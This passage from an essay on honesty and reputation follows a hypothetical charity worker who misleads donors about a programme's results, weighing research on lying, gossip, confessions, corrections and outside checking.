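Who the observers are also matters. Shalvi and colleagues cite an analysis of experiments in which two or more people had to lie together to gain anything, and about a fifth of the 2,716 participants lied as much as they could. In other research, people who shared a group identity cheated more and were more willing to cover up for one another. If an observer profits from a lie, an honest person may even get a reputation for letting the group down. Shalvi and colleagues mention preliminary results from a situation like this, in which the threat of gossip had no overall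 effect on honesty. Margaret's colleagues all depend on the same donors, so they may not be the best people to keep her honest.

### Is being honest the easiest way to look honest?

If other people were good enough at judging character, the drive to appear honest would do little harm, because the only way to look honest would be to be honest. Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, suggest that human honesty evolved for roughly this reason. By honesty they mean more than telling the truth. An honest person also gives up a benefit because, under some rule, it belongs to someone else.

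One argument starts with how people choose partners. People who hunted or traded together did better with partners who would share the proceeds, so they had reason to choose carefully. Among the Martu, an Aboriginal people of Western Australia, hunters most often chose to hunt with those who shared the most, rather than the most skilled. When everyone chooses carefully, people also need to be partners others would choose.

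One way to be chosen as a partner is to behave well only when it benefits you. But a person who calculates like this will sometimes cheat in the mistaken belief that nobody is looking, and end up without partners. Someone who simply dislikes cheating will pass up a few safe opportunities but avoid that outcome. Careful partners also try to work out why someone behaved well, since a person who was generous only for show may not be generous next time. Heintz and colleagues conclude that if partners can judge motives accurately enough, the best way to appear to have good motives is to have them.

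They treat self-respect as part of the same system. People can't keep track of what every potential partner thinks of them, but they can judge their own conduct as a partner would and try to keep a good opinion of themselves. On this account, Margaret's conscience acts as a rough estimate of her reputation.

The theory is a hypothesis about the distant past, and its weak point is the assumption that people judge one another well. Heintz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who met a partner beforehand predicted his choices better than chance, but that is a low standard, and strangers are barely better than chance at spotting lies. The theory also allows for a good deal of dishonesty. Heintz and colleagues expect people to make a selfish choice when they can justify it, because it then does no harm to their reputation or self-respect. Margaret's footnote is such a justification,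 so their account explains both why she doesn't invent trainees and why she might stop reading when she got to the footnote.

Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, offers advice for today that depends less on how well people read faces. When he considers an action, he imagines that choosing it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to break a promise to you, he considers what he would have lost if you had known he would break it. He thinks this usually leads to much the same decision as working out every way people might learn about him, including from his past conduct, the conduct of people like him, and their attempts to read his character.

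One might expect his rule to be too strict when a lie is very unlikely to come out. Christiano replies that people react much more strongly when they do discover such a lie, because they seldom get a chance to see how someone behaves when he thinks he is safe. In the earlier example, a lie that gained Margaret 10, and cost her 40 if people caught it, lost her 10 on average when they caught half of such lies. If they catch only one in 20 but react ten times as strongly, the average is the same:

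10 − 0.05 × 400 = −10

If their reaction stayed at 40, she would gain 8. So the argument depends on how much reactions can grow, and there must be a limit, since Margaret can lose her career only once. People may also react less strongly to a falsehood that she believed. Christiano admits that some of his reasons depend on a disputed theory of rational choice. He also doesn't promise never to lie, and would probably lie to keep a secret if refusing to answer would reveal it.

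His rule has one use he may not have intended. Margaret can't apply it to a slant she hasn't noticed, but she knows the cabinet is closed. She could ask whether she would leave it closed if everyone at the charity were going to learn that she was the kind of person who did.

### Three conditions

Reputation should keep Margaret honest if other people can check what she says, if she will have to deal with them again, and if admitting an error hurts her less than being caught. A small calculation shows that all three conditions must be met at once.

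Suppose her report did mislead the donors. If she owns up, she loses 6 straight away in embarrassment, and then a little more on every later report because readers trust her slightly less. Call that later loss *a*. If somebody else finds out, she loses the same 6, and then 5 on every later report. Let *q* be the chance that somebody finds out, and let *D* be the number of later reports, after allowing for the fact that she cares less about distant ones. Owning up is better for her if

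6 + aD < q(6 + 5D)

If she values each report at nine tenths of the one before, *D* is 9. If she values each at only half the one before, perhaps because she is about to leave, *D* is 1.

| Chance that somebody finds out | Later loss per report after owning up | Later reports (*D*) | Cost of owning up | Expected cost of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 9 | 15 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 15 | 5.1 |
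| 40% | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 9 | 28.5 | 20.4 |

The first row is the only one in which Margaret does better by owning up. Each of the other rows changes one condition, which is enough to reverse the result. If she expects to admit whatever she finds, she can use the same comparison to decide whether to open the cabinet, leaving aside her conscience, the donors, and any relief at being cleared.

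The second row is the most worrying because a long future with the charity makes her more secretive, when one would expect it to make her more careful. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, keeping quiet saves her 5.9 if she is about to leave and 9.9 if she is staying. A longer future helps only when *q* is greater than *a*/5, which is 20 per cent in this example. Below that, she has more to lose by confessing than by waiting, and the loss grows with every report she still has to write. The honest mechanic has a similar problem when customers can't check which repairs the cars needed.

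### Caring less about how one looks

The most direct remedy is to stop trying to look honest, as Valentine advises. If Margaret gave up that aim, she would have no reason to manage her image, and the process that undermines her honesty would not start. But it is hard to say exactly what she should give up, and other people's opinions are also a source of information about her.

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion of how to seem sane, one commenter agreed that someone who concentrates on coming across as sane is optimizing a proxy for sanity and may end up deceiving people. But the commenter objected that a person who says only reality matters, and not what others think, still has to rely on her own perception of reality. If she can't get others to see that she is sane, that is some evidence, though not proof, that she isn't. The objection applies equally well to honesty. If Margaret dismissed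 her colleague's complaint because she no longer cared how she looked, she would still be failing to check whether it was true.

Margaret should give some people's doubts more weight than others'. Suppose a colleague complains about 60 per cent of seriously misleading reports and about 20 per cent of sound ones. If Margaret initially saw a 20 per cent chance that her report was seriously misleading, his complaint should raise that to about 43 per cent. A complaint from someone who complains about every report should not change her estimate at all. She can take complaints seriously in this way without doing anything to improve the colleague's opinion of her.

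Another approach lets people care about their reputation as long as they don't seek a better one than they deserve. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) proposes a code for people who are comfortable "with not trying to appear any more honest than they are". Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had long tried never to say anything literally false. But he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hiding in his attic, so he couldn't truthfully claim to follow that rule without exception. Under his new rule, people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and, when asked, accurately describe the circumstances in which they would lie.

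The second part needs a safeguard against misuse. If a policeman could ask a man whether he would lie about hiding a fugitive, and the man had to answer truthfully, his answer might give the fugitive away. Yudkowsky therefore lets people decline questions that come too close to revealing the facts, and wants them to decline often enough when they have nothing to hide that a refusal reveals little. He also suggests that whenever people say something false, they ask themselves whether they would publicly defend it as a case where even a very honest person ought to lie.

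This removes the incentive to claim an absolute standard that nobody meets. There seem to be no experiments on people who follow the code. But strangers in Huppert and colleagues' experiments lost little trust by saying that lying is rarely okay, so someone who rarely lies could probably admit it without losing much trust.

Yudkowsky himself worries that people will take the code as permission to lie as long as they would admit it if asked, and that it may be too subtle for most people to follow. The larger problem for Margaret is that the code covers only lies she knows about. She could give a scrupulous account of when she would lie without mentioning her 70 per cent.

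"Deep honesty" is closer to Margaret's case. It means explaining what you believe and letting other people react as they will, instead of choosing true statements for their effect. In a deeply honest funding application, the applicant would mention their own worries about the project. Margaret would have written in her report that she thought the programme was good, that 70 per cent of those who finished had found work, and that she didn't know what had happened to the rest. Her wish to look honest would then no longer lead her to work on the signs of honesty.

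Supporters of speaking openly give two practical reasons for it. First, other people know things that the speaker doesn't, so a manager who hears about a problem may know how to solve it. Second, a speaker who tries out several messages and picks the one that seems likely to work best will probably overrate it, for the same reason that auction winners often pay too much. Readers who notice a sales pitch also have little reason to mention it, so the speaker doesn't learn that it failed.

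Deep honesty has obvious limits, which its supporters mostly accept. Some listeners want information so they can do harm, and others would rather not hear every private thought. One critic pointed out that a boss who tells an employee he is attracted to her may be deeply honest, and may also be harassing her. A more serious problem is the test its supporters recommend, which is to ask yourself whether saying something felt honest. Margaret's report felt honest to her. Deep honesty can keep her from managing the board's reactions, but she can't use it to find out whether her beliefs are wrong.

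### Choosing who does the checking

Margaret might do better to change who judges her and what they look at. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, advises people and organizations to be careful about whom they answer to. He thinks many well-meaning organizations mistakenly answer to "the public". Somebody misunderstands a statement, so the organization says less, which leads to more misunderstanding, until a press office handles everything and outsiders learn almost nothing. He prefers to have a small group of trusted people, such as auditors or a charity's board, examine the work closely, while a wider audience can see how that group examines it.

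A small group can follow the reasons behind an unusual decision, while a crowd will judge it by the standards all its members share. Frankel and Kartik's model supports part of this, since adding observers can leave the existing ones with worse information. But Habryka also warns that a group that is too small or too like-minded will miss things. Research on people who lie together strengthens that warning, because friends who share Margaret's interests may help her stay comfortable. She would do better to choose one person who knows how to count trainees and gains nothing from the result.

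Habryka also warns that if colleagues punish someone whenever she acts against her stated principles, she will be slow to change her mind even when she should. Margaret, for example, might keep using her old counting method just because she once defended it.

Outside checking compares the signs of honesty with the facts. Without it, people can reward the wrong person. In *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, Fonseca and Peters had participants pass on information about one another. People treated those they believed to be honest more favourably, but those who really were honest were not always treated better. In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) proposed that letting people check what they hear could make gossip more reliable. Nobody knows how much checking is enough. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* lists as an open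 question how much dishonesty, and what kind, a reputation system can tolerate before it breaks down.

There is better evidence about how to check for dishonesty. Shalvi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Kinneret Teodorescu and others in which people had repeated chances to gain by giving false answers. The researchers then began checking some answers and fining people for false ones. Some participants faced rare large fines and others frequent small ones, with the same expected fine. Both systems made people more honest, but the frequent small fines worked far better, especially on those who had cheated most. Crime rates also respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

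For the charity, this suggests recalculating one figure from every report and asking the writer to correct any mistake, instead of holding a large inquiry every few years. The figure should be chosen at random. In research on tax, people became less compliant just after an audit, apparently because they thought another was unlikely so soon. Penalties should also be small, because checkers may be less willing to enforce harsh ones.

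Counting trainees also works equally well whether Margaret lied or deceived herself, so it reduces the detection lag. But it covers only what somebody can count, and she could get every number right and still mislead readers through what she put first or left out. Research has also focused on accuracy. In a review of 169 studies of honesty at work, which Shalvi and colleagues cite, nearly three quarters concentrated on whether what people said was accurate. Far fewer looked at how people form, test and revise their beliefs, which is where Margaret went wrong.

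### Looking in private

Margaret might find it easier to open the cabinet if she didn't have to tell anyone what she found. Katja Grace similarly argues that promising to disclose everything discourages self-knowledge. Yudkowsky once heard someone suggest that people should practise lying so that they could consider unpopular ideas without fear of having to reveal them. He rejected this as bad for the soul and for cooperation, but agreed that fear of disclosure can distort what people believe.

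A right to silence is a milder solution to the same problem. If Margaret is free to say nothing and feels no guilt about it, she loses nothing by looking, so any curiosity or concern for the donors should be enough to make her walk down the corridor.

However, she probably would feel guilty, and the donors gain nothing from a discovery that she keeps to herself. They might also blame her more than she expects. According to Shalvi and colleagues, people who withhold an inconvenient truth out of kindness often consider this better than lying, while the people they keep it from tend to think it is as deceptive as a lie, or worse. A charity could compromise by letting its staff review their old reports in private, without having to confess past mistakes, as long as they use the better method from then on. It should make an exception when someone still relies on the old figure, as Margaret's donors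 may.

Even in complete privacy, where Margaret needn't fear the board, she might not really ask the question, because she would still be afraid of thinking worse of herself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes really asking whether one should do something from only appearing to ask. In his example, a person who really asks whether to be a vegan is prepared for either answer and for a change in her life, while someone who is pretending has already ruled one answer out. He suggests asking such questions alone, where nobody can overhear, but adds that "we are always overhearing ourselves". This fits research on self-image, which finds that people avoid unwelcome information even when nobody else would know.

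### Does admitting a mistake cost trust?

If owning up did her little harm, Margaret could look and tell people what she found. How much it harms her depends on what would have happened otherwise.

Five experiments with a total of 2,420 people tested how the public reacts when scientists admit they were wrong. The University of Houston's *Common: Being Wrong. Less Common: Admitting It* (2026) describes one in which 500 participants read an invented article about a scientist whose finding another researcher had failed to reproduce. The scientist then said he seemed to have been wrong, said he still thought the effect was real, or declined to comment. People considered scientists who admitted the error more trustworthy than those who refused or kept silent, and were more willing to see public money spent on their research.

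Experiments with fictional politicians have given similar results. Participants saw politicians who accepted criticism as warmer, more moral and more trustworthy than those who rejected it. But when the politician was leading in an upcoming election, this held only for participants who shared his politics.

In the scientist experiment, someone else exposed the problem before the scientist spoke. The experiment shows that people do better to admit a mistake that is already public, but Margaret is choosing between confessing and leaving a cabinet closed. Research on newspaper corrections is closer to her situation, because many readers would never have noticed the mistake. Nieman Lab's *The corrections dilemma* (2023) reports that corrections helped readers understand the news more accurately but reduced their trust in the reporting.

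So an admission can earn more trust than a denial but less than silence. Readers may be right to trust a newspaper less when they learn it made a mistake. But if they do, a newspaper that corrects itself will look worse than one that makes the same mistakes and hides them. The charity could reduce this unfairness by publishing how many figures it checked as well as how many it corrected. Readers would judge three corrections quite differently if they knew the charity had checked 300 figures.

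The explanation given for a failure also affects how far trust recovers. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) examined how people reacted when a human or robot partner let them down. Explaining the failure as an error repaired people's view of the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, while explaining it as a deliberate choice to take a risk repaired only their view of the partner's ability. Other research, with 4,707 people in six studies, found that showing awareness of one's own bad behaviour can reduce trust, because it makes the behaviour look more intentional.

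These reactions are understandable, since a deliberate slant reveals more about someone's character than a slip does. But they give Margaret a reason to call whatever happened a mistake, and she will find that easier to believe if she doesn't examine why she chose her wording. Making it less damaging to admit a problem therefore helps the donors get the right figure more than it helps her understand herself. The board could ask only for the corrected figure and the date she learned of the problem, so she would have less need for a flattering explanation.

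### When the confession is part of the performance

Writers have long suspected that people admit their faults to look good. The French nobleman François de La Rochefoucauld wrote in his *Maxims*, first published in 1665, that we confess small faults to persuade others that we have no large ones. He also wrote that we admit our faults so that our sincerity will repair the damage they have done to our reputation. He thought most apparent sincerity was a subtle way to win people's trust.

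If he is right, every reward for admitting mistakes creates another sign of honesty for people to fake. Margaret might tell the board about a misprint in an appendix, accept its thanks, and feel even less need to look at the enrolment records. Her confession would be true, but it would help hide the larger problem from both her and the board.

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre describes a "champion of sincerity" who demands that a friend admit to being a homosexual. The friend accepts that he has had sex with men but denies that this makes him a particular kind of person. The champion promises to be more lenient once the friend confesses. Sartre thinks both men are in "bad faith", his term for a kind of self-deception about one's own freedom. The friend avoids facing his conduct, while the champion wants him to earn forgiveness by describing himself as a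 thing with a fixed nature.

Sartre makes a similar point about a man who confesses that he is evil. By confessing, the man treats his evil as a settled fact about himself, so he no longer has to decide whether to continue it. He also places himself above it, as someone clear-sighted enough to admit it. Margaret could do the same by ruefully telling the board that she has always been too enthusiastic about her programmes. She would seem very candid while leaving the 70 per cent unchanged.

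Carlsmith has noticed something similar in people who say they know they should give up meat or give more to charity, but that they are selfish. Sometimes they say this with real pain, but sometimes they sound oddly cheerful, and he doubts they would use the same tone about a wrong that other people would punish them for. He still thinks it is good for people to be able to admit that they are failing to live up to their values, even if they don't expect to change, because otherwise they may have to distort their values to fit their behavior.

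La Rochefoucauld and Sartre base their suspicion on observations and arguments rather than measurements, and it is hard to disprove because it can explain any confession. A suspicious colleague could say that Margaret admits a small fault to hide a large one, or admits a large one to show off her courage, so her colleagues could never clear her by studying her motives.

They can ask whether the confession helps the people she misled. A letter telling donors what share of everyone who enrolled found work would help them even if Margaret wrote it partly to be admired, while a sincere letter about her lifelong struggle with over-enthusiasm would not.
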